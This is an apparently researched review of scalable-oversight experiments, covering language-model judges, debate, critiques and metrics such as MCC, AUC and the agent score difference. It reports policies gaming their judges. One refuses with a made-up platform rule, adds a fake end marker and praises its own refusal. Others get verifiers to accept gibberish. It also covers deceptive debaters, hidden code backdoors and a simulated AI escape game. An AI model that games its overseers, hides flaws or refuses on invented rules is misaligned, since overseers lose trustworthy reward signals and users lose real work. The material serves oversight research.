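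The researchers then read about 100 outputs and found that the policy consistently used the same strategy. When asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to succeed, for example, it refused, citing a made-up platform rule against writing text. It then added a marker that appeared to end the response, followed by a note praising the refusal as correct. Rewriting the reference model's instructions to warn against the trick did not help, and the trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which judges a different benchmark.

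Policies trained against judges that had not learned from the reference model's reasoning fooled those judges but not the reference, so the gap was easy to see. An overseer that closely imitates the reference probably misses some of the same errors. GPT-4.1's failure shows that outputs that fool one model can also fool a second, so a person should read a sample of them.

### Room to improve, sound labels and a closed answer key

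A suitable task is hard for both the policy and the judge. If the policy already solves nearly every problem, training has little to improve and the judge sees few wrong answers. Critiques have nothing to add if the judge already catches nearly every error. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge*, dropped four datasets on which their models already scored near the maximum, including HumanEval+, a set of programming problems. A researcher can make a task harder by handicapping the models, for instance by cutting short their reasoning, but this may change the kinds of errors they make. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, suggest looking for tasks on which a weak, a middling and a strong model perform at clearly different levels. These models can then serve as judge, policy and reference, respectively.

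A policy may also have room to improve that the training method cannot use. Wang trained two small policies on school mathematics with rewards from various judges, and neither became noticeably more accurate. The judges were the obvious suspects. A control run then rewarded the same policies for true answers instead. The policy with 1.5 billion parameters gained 5.4 percentage points, so in its case the judges were to blame. The policy with 0.5 billion gained only 2.2 points, with a confidence interval that included zero, so its failure to improve is not evidence against the judges. (Some judges did make it much worse: under one with 1 billion parameters, its accuracy fell from 33% to 2%.)

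Accurate labels matter because a wrong label makes a correct verdict look like an error. Suppose 600 of 1,000 answers are right, the judge is flawless, and 5% of the labels are wrong at random. The judge will appear to accept 30 wrong answers and reject 20 right ones. Elasky and colleagues abandoned three datasets because of poor labels, many of which were machine-generated.

Labels that are accurate at the start can also become unreliable during training. Wang's script took the number after a special marker as the final answer, or the last number in the text if the marker was missing, and some policies stopped using the marker as training went on. Wang therefore checked 300 answers that a judge had accepted and the script had marked wrong. The script had misread 17 of them, 12 from one policy-judge pair. Researchers should repeat such checks on the trained policy's outputs, particularly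 where the judge and the label disagree.

True scores have to stay out of training, since a developer would not have them in real use. A researcher can easily let them in by accident, for example by reporting the training step with the highest true accuracy, which means using true scores to decide when to stop. Kenton and colleagues report peak accuracy, but they put more weight on whether accuracy stays high afterwards, because a developer without true scores can't tell where the peak is.

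### Right answers from bad reasoning

Many mathematics experiments count an output as correct if its final answer matches the key. A policy can pass this test even when its reasoning doesn't support the answer. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a solution in which the policy sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get $x = -827$, and on the next line gives the correct answer, $x = 73$. In another, the policy finds the wrong two numbers, but the required answer is only their sum, and $9 + 20$ equals $7 + 22$.

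*Right Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that models often reach correct answers to olympiad problems through flawed reasoning. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025), the average failure rate across models was 85% for logical gaps and 7% for miscalculations. Larger models got more final answers right, but the share of solutions with both a right answer and valid steps levelled off. Today's models are much better at proofs, but matching the answer key still doesn't show that a model's reasoning is valid, since it may have guessed.

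The problem gets worse when a critic takes part. If a solution reaches the right answer through an invalid step, and the judge rejects it because the critic accurately reported that step, the result counts as a false rejection and an honest critique looks spurious. Kenton and colleagues avoided some of this confusion by telling the judge and the critic that only the final answer counted. But then the judge can't reject a solution just because it sees a flaw. It may have to work out the right answer itself, which is much harder than confirming one bad step, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this removes some of debate's theoretical advantage. Grading the individual steps would avoid the problem but take more work.

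### One thousand answers, four judges

Suppose that a policy answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right, and that four judges mark the same answers.

| Judge | Right answers accepted (of 600) | Wrong answers accepted (of 400) | Score gap (points) | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 540 | 80 | +2 | 0.71 |
| B | 590 | 320 | +31 | 0.31 |
| C | 240 | 20 | −34 | 0.39 |
| D | 360 | 240 | 0 | 0 |

Judge A accepts 620 answers, so the average overseer score is 62%. The average true score is 60%, so the gap is 2 points. Judge B is far too generous, and judge C is far too harsh.

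Judge D has the smallest gap but is useless. It accepts 60% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, so its verdict carries no information about whether an answer is right. The gap is zero only because 240 false acceptances cancel 240 false rejections. Right and wrong answers would earn the same average reward, which would not train the policy to get more answers right.

The last column of the table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the verdicts follow the truth:

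$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{N_{\text{accepted}} \times N_{\text{right}} \times N_{\text{wrong}} \times N_{\text{rejected}}}}$$

$TP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of right answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and $FP$ and $TN$ are the numbers of wrong answers that it accepts and rejects. Each $N$ is a total, so $N_{\text{accepted}}$ counts all the answers that the judge accepts, whether right or wrong. A flawless judge has an MCC of 1, a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has 0, and one that is always wrong has −1. For judge D the numerator is $360 \times 160 - 240 \times 240 = 0$. For judge A,

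$$\frac{540 \times 320 - 80 \times 60}{\sqrt{620 \times 600 \times 400 \times 380}} \approx 0.71.$$

Kenton and colleagues chose MCC because it uses all four counts and can detect a judge that has become either too harsh or too generous. They treat a falling MCC during training as their sign of reward hacking.

MCC is not enough by itself, though. Judges B and C have similar MCCs but would have very different effects in training, since B rewards 320 wrong answers and C only 20. MCC also depends on how many answers are right. If the policy improves until 900 of its answers are right while judge A still accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, the judge's MCC falls from 0.71 to 0.56. So a moderate fall during successful training is not always a sign of hacking. Wrong labels also lower MCC. With 5% of labels wrong, the flawless judge described earlier would have a measured MCC of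 only 0.90.

### What else to report

The false acceptance and false rejection rates do not have this problem, because the first is calculated only from wrong answers and the second only from right ones. Judge A accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, and would still do so with the better policy. The rates also distinguish B, which accepts 80% of wrong answers and rejects 2% of right ones, from C, which accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 60% of right ones. False acceptances deserve particular attention because they reinforce bad work.

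All these figures describe the judge, which can stay accurate while the policy learns nothing, so researchers also need to report the policy's accuracy alongside the share of its answers that the judge accepts. In one of Wang's pairings, the judge went from accepting 57% of the policy's answers to held-out problems to accepting 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. The gap therefore widened from 24 points to 66.

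A policy's measured accuracy depends on how it produces its answers. A language model can pick each next token partly at random or always take the most likely one. After 50 training steps, one of Wang's policies had gained 23 points in accuracy with random sampling but only 3.5 points when it always took the most likely token, and the smaller gain could not be distinguished from noise. Training had mostly made the policy more consistent, without clearly improving its mathematics. Measuring only sampled answers would have overstated how much the policy learned from the judge.

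Elasky and colleagues summarise a judge's performance with macro-F1. For right answers, the F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

The score for wrong answers uses $TN$ in place of $TP$, and macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. Judge A gets 0.85. Plain accuracy can make a judge that always gives the same verdict look better than it is. In one of the consultancy tests, the judge agreed with the consultant every time, so its accuracy was 60.8% but its macro-F1 was only 0.378.

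A reader of their post objected that macro-F1 favours judges with balanced verdicts even if the verdicts are random. The objection has some force, since judge D gets 0.50 and a judge that accepted all 1,000 answers would get 0.375, although both are useless. Debate could therefore look better than consultancy just because it makes judges agree less often. Elasky and colleagues replied with an estimate of this effect for one pair of models on programming problems. Random verdicts with the same tendencies would have given debate an advantage of about 1 point, while the actual advantage was 14. They also recalculated their results with Youden's $J$, which is the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted. $J$ is zero for every judge whose verdicts are unrelated to whether answers are right. Debate kept its advantage on this measure in the pairings where they had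 found one. If the training reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, $J$ is also the average reward for a right answer minus the average reward for a wrong one. It is 0.70 under judge A, 0.18 under B and 0.35 under C.

A gain in accuracy is easier to interpret next to what training on true answers would have achieved. Kenton and colleagues report the share of that distance which debate recovered:

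$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{A_{\text{debate}} - A_{\text{direct}}}{A_{\text{true}} - A_{\text{direct}}}.$$

Here $A_{\text{direct}}$ is the policy's peak accuracy under direct grading, and $A_{\text{true}}$ is its peak accuracy when the reward comes from the answer key. The reported accuracies were 72.6% with direct grading, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the answer key, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap between direct grading and the answer key.

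That share is uncertain because the whole distance was under 5 points and the accuracy from training on true answers came from a single run. If that run's accuracy had been 75.9%, the lower end of its confidence interval, the share would have been about 66%. When training on true answers barely helps, as with Wang's smaller policy, the share is almost meaningless, so the three accuracies should always appear beside it.

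### The agent score difference

Judge accuracy also depends on how honest the policy is. Sudhir and colleagues show this with a setup they call OpenTrust, in which a model picks an answer and the judge always accepts it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer to school mathematics problems more than 90% of the time, so a judge that always accepted its answer would be more than 90% accurate. That would beat many real oversight methods, even though the judge checks nothing and would also accept a dishonest model's answers.

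Their alternative, the agent score difference (ASD), compares how well a model does by arguing for the truth with how well it does by arguing for a falsehood:

$$\mathrm{ASD} = \ln p_{\text{true}} - \ln p_{\text{false}}.$$

To calculate the ASD, the researcher runs the same question twice. In one run the model argues for the right answer, and $p_{\text{true}}$ is the probability the judge then gives that answer. In the other run the model argues for a wrong answer, and $p_{\text{false}}$ is the probability the judge gives that wrong answer. The two probabilities need not add up to 1, because the judge hears different arguments in each run. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust both are 1, so the ASD is 0.

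An oversight method therefore does well on this measure if it leads the judge to score honest arguments higher than deceptive ones, whichever kind today's models would choose to make. A method that makes the judge more sceptical of every argument can still improve its ASD, provided that it lowers the scores of false arguments more than those of true ones.

Because the ASD uses logarithms, probabilities of 0.2 and 0.15 give the same result as 0.8 and 0.6, although the honest model gains far less from being honest in the first case. A probability of zero makes the result infinite. Sudhir and colleagues use squared errors instead in their experiments, and their formula simplifies to $2(p_{\text{true}} - p_{\text{false}})$, which gives 0.4 for the larger pair and 0.1 for the smaller. If the judge answers only yes or no, the average of this difference is twice Youden's $J$ for a set containing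 one right and one wrong answer to each question. Because every question has one of each, harder questions cannot distort the comparison by having more of the wrong answers.

The squared-error version was tested on 100 school mathematics questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and stronger models, some with a calculator, as the agents. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42. A judge that heard a single argument scored 1.23, about the same as a judge that decided alone (1.24). Consultancy, in which the judge could also question the consultant, scored only 0.28 to 0.37. Being able to ask questions seems to have made this judge easier to mislead.

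The sample was small and the questions were easy. The agents lied because the researchers told them to, and a model that had learned to deceive might argue quite differently. The measure is also an average, so it can hide a few questions on which lying is highly rewarded. Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future work should look at the worst cases too, since a single piece of dangerous code that gets past the judge could cause a catastrophe.

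### Whether the judge found the real flaw

Judge A rejects 320 of the 400 wrong answers. Suppose someone reads its explanations and finds that it named the actual error in 200 cases and objected to something harmless in the other 120. Every measure so far would count all 320 rejections as equally good.

Recchia and colleagues argue that the difference matters for predicting what will happen on harder tasks. A judge that rejects bad answers for the wrong reasons may be relying on a rule of thumb, such as distrust of long solutions, that will stop working. Knowing the real flaws also helps explain why a method gets worse as questions get harder. The judge may be making more mistakes without favouring either side, or honest arguments may be losing their advantage, so that debaters turn to misleading ones. Judge accuracy would fall in both cases, but only the second would train models to deceive.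 A researcher who knows where the errors are can check whether the debaters are pointing at them.

To allow such checks, they assembled five datasets, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban, with expert notes on the errors in the flawed solutions. They then tested whether models could tell flawed solutions from correct ones and identify the error. The two abilities did not always go together. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at spotting that a solution was flawed but worse at identifying the flaw.

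The hardest test used arguments about computer programs. Each argument correctly judged whether a program worked but gave a faulty reason, and the model had to explain the fault. An overseer is in the same position when a critic is right that an output is bad but wrong about why, and few of the usual measures would detect the problem. The best model succeeded in 40% of cases and human experts in only 26%, so part of the difficulty may be that skilled programmers disagree about what counts as the error.

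The grading adds some uncertainty because a Claude model checked whether each explanation matched the expert's, and Recchia and colleagues warn that it may have favoured certain styles of description. Experimenters also introduced many of the flaws deliberately, and a policy trained to persuade a judge may make errors that are harder to identify.

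## Choosing an overseer: its own accuracy and its distance from the policy

Without a critic, the overseer has to catch every error by itself, and the policy takes much longer to start fooling some overseers than others. Researchers explain this either by the difference in ability between the policy and the overseer or by the overseer's own accuracy. If the difference matters most, a mediocre overseer is good enough for a weak policy, but the developer needs a new one whenever the policy catches up. If accuracy matters most, a mediocre overseer is unsafe even with a weak policy.

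Kenton and colleagues favour the gap account, and write that reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. They found that hacking began sooner when they stopped their judge from reasoning before its verdict, though an extra debate turn partly offset this. But a judge that can't reason first is both less accurate and further behind the policy, so the result fits either account.

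### Twelve pairings of policy and judge

Wang designed the school-mathematics experiment to distinguish between the accounts. The two policies, Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, initially solved 33% and 61% of held-out problems. The eight judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. Wang ran 12 of the 16 possible policy-judge pairings, two to four times each, and never updated the judges.

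The judge read a problem and a solution, without the answer key, and had to say immediately whether the final answer was correct. The reward came from the odds it gave to "Yes":

$$L = \ln\frac{p_{\text{yes}}}{p_{\text{no}}}, \qquad \text{reward} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(kL+c)}}.$$

Wang fitted the constants $k$ and $c$ to answers from before training. The policy wrote eight solutions to each problem, and training reinforced those with above-average rewards.

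The measure of judge accuracy was AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a judge gives three right answers 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong answers 0.6 and 0.2. The right answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. A judge that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1. Unlike the Matthews coefficient, AUC does not depend on the judge's pass mark or on how many answers are right.

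Wang set each pass mark so that the judge accepted 80% of right answers before training, then tracked how many wrong answers got through. If the false acceptance rate starts at $a_0$ and later reaches $a$, the fooled fraction is

$$h = \frac{a - a_0}{1 - a_0}.$$

It is 0 if training has changed nothing and 1 if the judge now accepts every wrong answer. The table gives results for seven pairings. Arrows show the change from the start of training to step 150, and the last column averages $h$ over steps 101 to 150.

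| Judge | Policy | AUC at start | Answers accepted | Accuracy | Final fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% | 0.67 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% | 0.85 |
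| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% | 0.41 |

The score gap widened in all 11 pairings for which Wang recorded acceptance. Even the best judge only slowed the widening, and its gap with the small policy grew from 14 points to 25. More accurate judges, as measured by AUC, tended to end with a lower fooled fraction (rank correlation −0.69 over the 12 pairings, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The larger judge in each family also ended with a lower fooled fraction than the smaller one, but size did not predict the fooled fraction across families. The three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended at 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

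Most of the wrong answers that the judges accepted contained ordinary mistakes. In a sample of 220, 127 had a wrong plan, 54 had an arithmetic slip and 28 misread a quantity. The strongest judge in the experiment, the 7B Qwen model, gave 0.82 out of 1 to a solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. Before training, the small policy already wrote fluent wrong solutions and the judges accepted some of them, so the policy could get wrong answers accepted without learning a new kind of error.

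### The matched pairs

To test the gap account directly, Wang compared pairings in which the judge with the bigger lead over its policy was the less accurate one. The lead is the log-odds of the judge's AUC minus the log-odds of the policy's starting accuracy. The 3B Qwen judge had a lead of 2.40 over the small policy, and the 7B Qwen judge had a lead of 1.49 over the larger one. The 3B judge's fooled fraction reached 0.5 after about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the 7B judge, whereas the gap account predicts that the 3B judge would last at least as long. In the second comparison, the 1.5B judge had a bigger lead than the 3B judge (1.76 compared with 0.99) but also reached 0.5 sooner, after 19 steps compared with 37.

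The gap account also implies that a stronger policy should fool the same judge sooner. With the 3B judge, the stronger policy took slightly longer to reach a fooled fraction of 0.3 (about 23 steps, compared with 17). With the 7B judge, the two policies reached 0.3 at about the same time. The stronger policy reached 0.5 much sooner, but that threshold is just above the level where this judge's fooled fraction settled, so the timing is not very informative.

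These comparisons count against the gap account, but 12 pairings are too few to settle the matter. For a given policy, the lead is the log-odds of AUC minus a constant, so ranking the judges by lead or by AUC gives the same order. Only differences between the two policies can distinguish the two accounts. The final fooled fraction correlated less strongly with the lead (−0.30) than with AUC (−0.69), but the 95% interval for the difference just reaches zero. That interval is also too narrow, because it treats pairings that share a judge or a policy as independent. For the speed of hacking, neither correlation was clearly different from zero.

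The experiment also provides little evidence about judges weaker than the policy, the case that matters most for scalable oversight. Only one judge, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, was smaller than its policy. It could solve 58.5% of the problems itself, close to the policy's 61%. The policy fooled it about as quickly as it fooled the 1.5B Qwen2.5 judge, so there was no sign that a capability gap mattered, but the gap was very small. Both policies were tiny by current standards, the task was easy, and the judges could not reason before answering. Wang notes that testing two policy sizes cannot rule out a threshold above which more capable policies exploit a judge much more effectively.

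### Oversight as a game with ratings

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied the ability difference more directly. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer, which they call the Guard, and an adversary, which they call Houdini. Each model gets one rating for playing the overseer and another for playing the adversary. These are Elo ratings, the system that chess players use, and they give the overseer's chance of winning:

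$$P(\text{overseer wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

Equal ratings give an even chance. An adversary rated 400 points higher leaves the overseer with a 9% chance.

Up to 15 models played four games against one another. In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly killing them. In Debate, the judge is the overseer and the debaters are the adversaries. In Backdoor Code, the adversary hides a flaw in a working program, and the overseer has to notice that something is wrong. In Wargames, an AI system at a fictional company tries to escape over five simulated months while a monitor tries to contain it, and a third model narrates and decides who won.

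The researchers then compared each game rating with the model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two answers is better. They modeled the game rating as flat while a player is too weak for the game, rising linearly with general ability once the player is capable, and flat again once the player has mastered the game.

On the straight stretch, let the overseer's game rating rise by $m_G$ points for each point of general ability, and the adversary's by $m_H$. If the overseer has general ability $g$ and the adversary is $\Delta$ points ahead, then for some constant $c$,

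$$E_H - E_G = c + (m_H - m_G)\,g + m_H\,\Delta.$$

When the slopes are equal, the middle term vanishes and only the lead $\Delta$ matters, as in the gap account. When $m_H$ is zero, the lead drops out and only the overseer's own ability matters, which is close to the judge account. Either case can occur within the same model, depending on the game.

In Debate and Wargames, the adversary's rating was roughly flat while the overseer's rose with general ability, so these games look more like the judge account. In Mafia both ratings rose, the overseer's faster. Backdoor Code was the worrying case, because the adversary's rating rose steeply and the overseer's hardly at all. More capable models produced a working backdoor more often, but they did not hide their flaws better, and the overseer was no less likely to spot a backdoor that worked.

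Engels and colleagues also calculate how often oversight would succeed against an adversary 400 Arena points ahead of the first trusted overseer. Their calculation allows a chain, in which the trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still, and every link has to hold. With the best number of links, success rates were 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. Debate reached 51.7%, but a judge that tosses a coin would get 50%. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, a post about the paper, the researchers add that success quickly falls to almost nothing beyond a difference of about 1,000 points. (For Debate, the floor is a coin toss.)

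These figures are extrapolations. The models' Arena ratings spanned only 274 points, from 1103 to 1377, so a 400-point lead is already outside the data. The calculation assumes that the straight lines continue, that the links in a chain succeed or fail independently, and that Arena votes measure general ability. The adversaries were also following instructions to deceive, and none had practised against its overseer.

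### Where the two studies conflict

Engels and colleagues found that oversight generally succeeds less often as the adversary's lead over the overseer grows, but in Wang's matched pairs, the judge with the larger advantage over the policy failed sooner. Both results could not hold if the difference in ability were enough to predict how well oversight works. The direct conflict is small, though, because nearly all of Wang's judges were at least as strong as the policy, while Engels and colleagues focus mainly on weaker overseers.

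Engels and colleagues measure how often an overseer wins against an adversary trying to deceive it, whereas Wang measures how much the judge's verdicts deteriorate when training rewards whatever it accepts. Wang's policies wrote 64 solutions per training step, or 9,600 over 150 steps. Selecting from so many attempts can turn up the kinds of errors the judge misses, even if the policy has no skill at deception. That may be why the policy's ability mattered so little. In a single game, the adversary has to rely on the ability it already has to outwit the overseer.

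The accounts also overlap. Wang calculated AUC separately for each policy's answers, and all four judges that graded both policies had a lower AUC on the stronger policy's answers. The 1.5B Qwen judge, for example, fell from 0.740 to 0.677. A more capable policy probably makes mistakes that are harder to spot, so some of the effect of a wider gap would appear as lower judge accuracy. An AUC measured on the policy's own outputs includes that part of the effect, unlike accuracy on a public benchmark.

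### Ability that the judge does not use

A judge can be much more capable than the policy and still accept most of its mistakes. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model judge its own answers to grade-school problems. The model had to write these answers without reasoning first. Over training, the share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, though only about 20% were right. The same model could solve 93% of the problems when it reasoned through them. A 14-billion-parameter judge still accepted 77% of the wrong answers.

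Telling the judge to recompute the answer did not help much, and the judge still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, the rate fell to 1.2%. A judge that follows this rule accepts a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake itself, so its false acceptance rate cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems. The rule therefore depends on how well the judge can solve the problems. On programming problems, writing an answer first made a small judge slightly worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. The rule also needs answers that the judge can match exactly, and it would reject correct work on any problem the judge can't solve. The judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment could solve about 66% of the problems, so a similar judge would reject many right answers under this rule.

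An overseer that is accurate on ordinary answers can also be easy to exploit. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) studied verifiers, which are judges that compare the policy's answer with an answer key. They fine-tuned one, raising its precision from 68% to 73% and the share of right answers it recognised from 49% to 62%. After about 450 training steps, the policy learned to get answers accepted by writing a single bracket or a long run of gibberish. The policy did not exploit the less accurate original verifier in the same training, although empty symbols fooled that verifier 24% of the time in direct tests. The researchers suspect that their policy was too weak to find the flaw. If so, the policy's ability does matter for some kinds of exploit.

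Larger verifiers were not reliably harder to fool either. One kind of fake answer fooled a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in 16.6% of attempts but never fooled the 14-billion-parameter version. A 3-billion-parameter verifier that gave its verdict without writing out any reasoning was accurate and hard to exploit, and its rewards stayed close to the true scores throughout training.

### Measuring false acceptances before and during training

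A developer choosing between judges should collect answers from the policy, label them, and measure how many of the wrong ones each judge accepts. The labelled answers must be separate from any used to write the judge's instructions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the small subset used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full set. If a judge accepts 16% of 200 wrong answers, that rate is accurate to within about 5 percentage points.

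The policy's error rate also matters, because a policy that is right 90% of the time cannot have a gap above 10 points. Zhou multiplies this error rate by the false acceptance rate. In the eight pairings where Wang compared possible warning signs, this product tracked the final fooled fraction slightly better than AUC did (rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.76, ignoring sign). A more elaborate measure reached 0.95 but predicted the results for three new judges less accurately than AUC did.

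Measurements taken before training are not enough to choose an overseer. Between the start of training and near the end, the share of the small policy's wrong answers that the judge accepted rose from 27% to 86% for the 3B Qwen judge, from 28% to 76% for the 8B Llama judge, and from 27% to 89% for the 7B OLMo judge. The fooled fraction typically passed 0.3 within 13 to 50 steps, so a developer who waited until step 100 to check would have found the problem too late in every pairing.

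A short trial run against each candidate judge would reveal some of this in advance. Wang's later pairings took only 2.5 to 4.4 GPU-hours each, and the four judges that graded both policies ranked in the same order for each, so a trial with the small policy would have identified the right judge for the larger one. This is encouraging, though the larger policy was only three times the size. Best-of-n sampling is a test that takes even less compute. When Zhou let a judge choose among 16 programs for each problem, the gap rose from 20 points to 59, while the share of chosen programs that worked barely changed.

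## Adding critiques to the overseer's judgment

How much a critique helps depends on why the judge misses errors, which is hard to determine when the judge is a language model, because nobody chose its weaknesses. For *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking*, Yoav, Juan V and colleagues (2025) instead built overseers with flaws they chose, for the simplified version of Codenames described earlier. They trained policies under direct grading, consultancy and critiques, and recorded which flaws each method corrected.

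### The game and the guesser

In ordinary Codenames, two teams share a grid of 25 words. One player on each team knows which words belong to which team and gives a one-word clue and the number of words it refers to. The teammates then guess, and their turn ends if they pick a word that isn't theirs. The study uses only the first clue of a game, with six good words and four bad ones.

The guesser is a fixed embedding model. It represents each word as a vector, a long list of numbers, and related words have vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of a clue $c$ and a word $u$ is

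$$\cos(c,u) = \frac{c \cdot u}{\lVert c\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert},$$

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The guesser picks the most similar words first, and the true score is the number of good words it picks before a bad one.

Even a clue with no connection to the words has an average true score above zero. If every ordering of the ten words is equally likely, each of the six good words has a one-in-five chance of ranking above all four bad ones, so the average true score is $6 \times \tfrac15 = 1.2$.

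Embedding models can imitate human players fairly well. In *Communicate to Play* (2024), embeddings trained on players' choices generally matched those choices better than prompted Llama 2 models did, though not when the task was to choose a clue. The Codenames study does not depend on the guesser resembling a human player, because the guesser defines the true score, so a clue that would baffle a person can still score 6.

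### Overseers with chosen flaws

Researchers simulated flawed overseers well before this study. *B-Pref* (2021), a set of tests for training on preferences, uses simulated teachers that compare two clips of behaviour. Some pick the wrong clip at random with a fixed probability. Others skip a comparison when neither clip shows much of value. A short-sighted teacher gives a moment $k$ steps before the end of the clip a weight of $\gamma^k$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$, a moment ten steps before the end counts about a third as much as the last one.

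Random mistakes usually do less damage than mistakes a policy can learn to trigger. *Checking the Checkers* describes a model that scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark after training with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without the reversals. In a separate arithmetic experiment, the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and the policy ended up getting 0.6% of its answers right, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker.

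The flaws in the Codenames study are of the second kind, because a policy can look for clues that trigger them. The flawless overseer finds the bad word closest to the clue, then counts the good words that are even closer.

The lazy overseer checks only four of the six good words, so it tends to score too low, like a legislative aide who doesn't bother to add up all of a housing bill's benefits. The negligent overseer checks only two of the four bad words, so it tends to score too high, like an aide who misses a loophole. The biased overseer checks every word but multiplies the similarity of two of the bad words by 0.5. It also scores too high, like an aide who is so fond of a drafting device that she plays down its harm.

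### One clue under direct grading

Suppose that the policy gives the clue "harbour", and that the guesser's similarities are as follows. (The words and numbers are invented.)

| Word | Kind | Similarity to the clue |
|---|---|---|
| ship | good | 0.71 |
| port | good | 0.64 |
| anchor | good | 0.58 |
| beach | bad | 0.55 |
| sailor | good | 0.52 |
| bridge | bad | 0.45 |
| rope | good | 0.40 |
| gull | good | 0.31 |
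| train | bad | 0.30 |
| piano | bad | 0.20 |

The guesser picks "ship", "port" and "anchor", then hits "beach" and stops. The true score is 3.

A negligent overseer that skips "beach" and "bridge" treats "train", with a similarity of 0.30, as the closest bad word. All six good words are more similar to the clue than that, so it gives the clue a 6. A biased overseer that halves the similarity of "beach" and "bridge", to 0.275 and 0.225, also treats "train" as the closest bad word and gives a 6. A lazy overseer that skips "port" and "anchor" finds only one good word, "ship", that is more similar to the clue than "beach", so it gives a 1.

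These are close to worst cases, because the overseers in the study stop partway through a list, and the words they miss aren't necessarily the ones closest to the clue.

### The same clue with a claim and a critique

In the consultancy arrangement, the policy also lists the words it expects the guesser to pick, called targets. The overseer only has to decide whether the guesser would pick all of them before any bad word. If the policy lists "ship", "port", "anchor" and "sailor" as targets, its claim is false because the guesser would pick the bad word "beach" (0.55) before "sailor" (0.52).

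The lazy overseer now gets this right, because its flaw was that it stopped looking for good words, and the policy has listed the ones that matter. The negligent overseer still skips "beach" and "bridge", finds that all four targets beat "train", and accepts the claim, as does the biased one.

The critique arrangement adds a critic, which names a bad word and a target and says that the guesser would pick the bad word first. The overseer checks only that comparison for each critique. It rejects the policy's claim if at least one critique is valid, and otherwise accepts it. If the critic names "beach" against "sailor", the overseer compares 0.55 for "beach" with 0.52 for "sailor" and rejects the claim. The negligent overseer also rejects it, although it would never have looked at "beach" without the critique.

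If the critic names "piano" against "ship", the critique fails because 0.20 is less than 0.71, and the false claim passes. This happens because the critic chose the wrong comparison, even though the overseer judged it correctly.

The biased overseer fails even with the best critique. It halves the similarity of "beach" to 0.275, concludes that the guesser would pick "sailor" first, and accepts the claim.

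A critique can therefore make up for an overseer's failure to look at something, but only if the overseer judges it correctly once the critic points it out.

A good critic can get past a mild bias by choosing a blatant flaw. If the overseer multiplies the similarity of "beach" by $f$, the critique against "sailor" succeeds only when $0.55f > 0.52$, so even a 6% discount defeats it. But if the policy had claimed all six words, the critic could name "beach" against "gull" (0.31), and that critique would succeed whenever $f$ is above 0.564. At the study's value of $f = 0.5$, every possible critique of the six-word claim fails.

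Yoav and colleagues suggest that several overseers could help if their biases differ. If three overseers vote and only one underrates "beach", the other two uphold the critique and the false claim fails. If all three underrate it, voting doesn't help. The oversight method would then have to reward the policy for correcting the overseers' own standards, which the researchers call "a tall order".

### What the game leaves out

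Every overseer in the game checks each critique by making the comparison, but language-model judges may not. Elasky and colleagues found that in two of five model pairings, the judge did much less checking of its own once a critic had spoken. It treated the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself, and debate did no better than consultancy.

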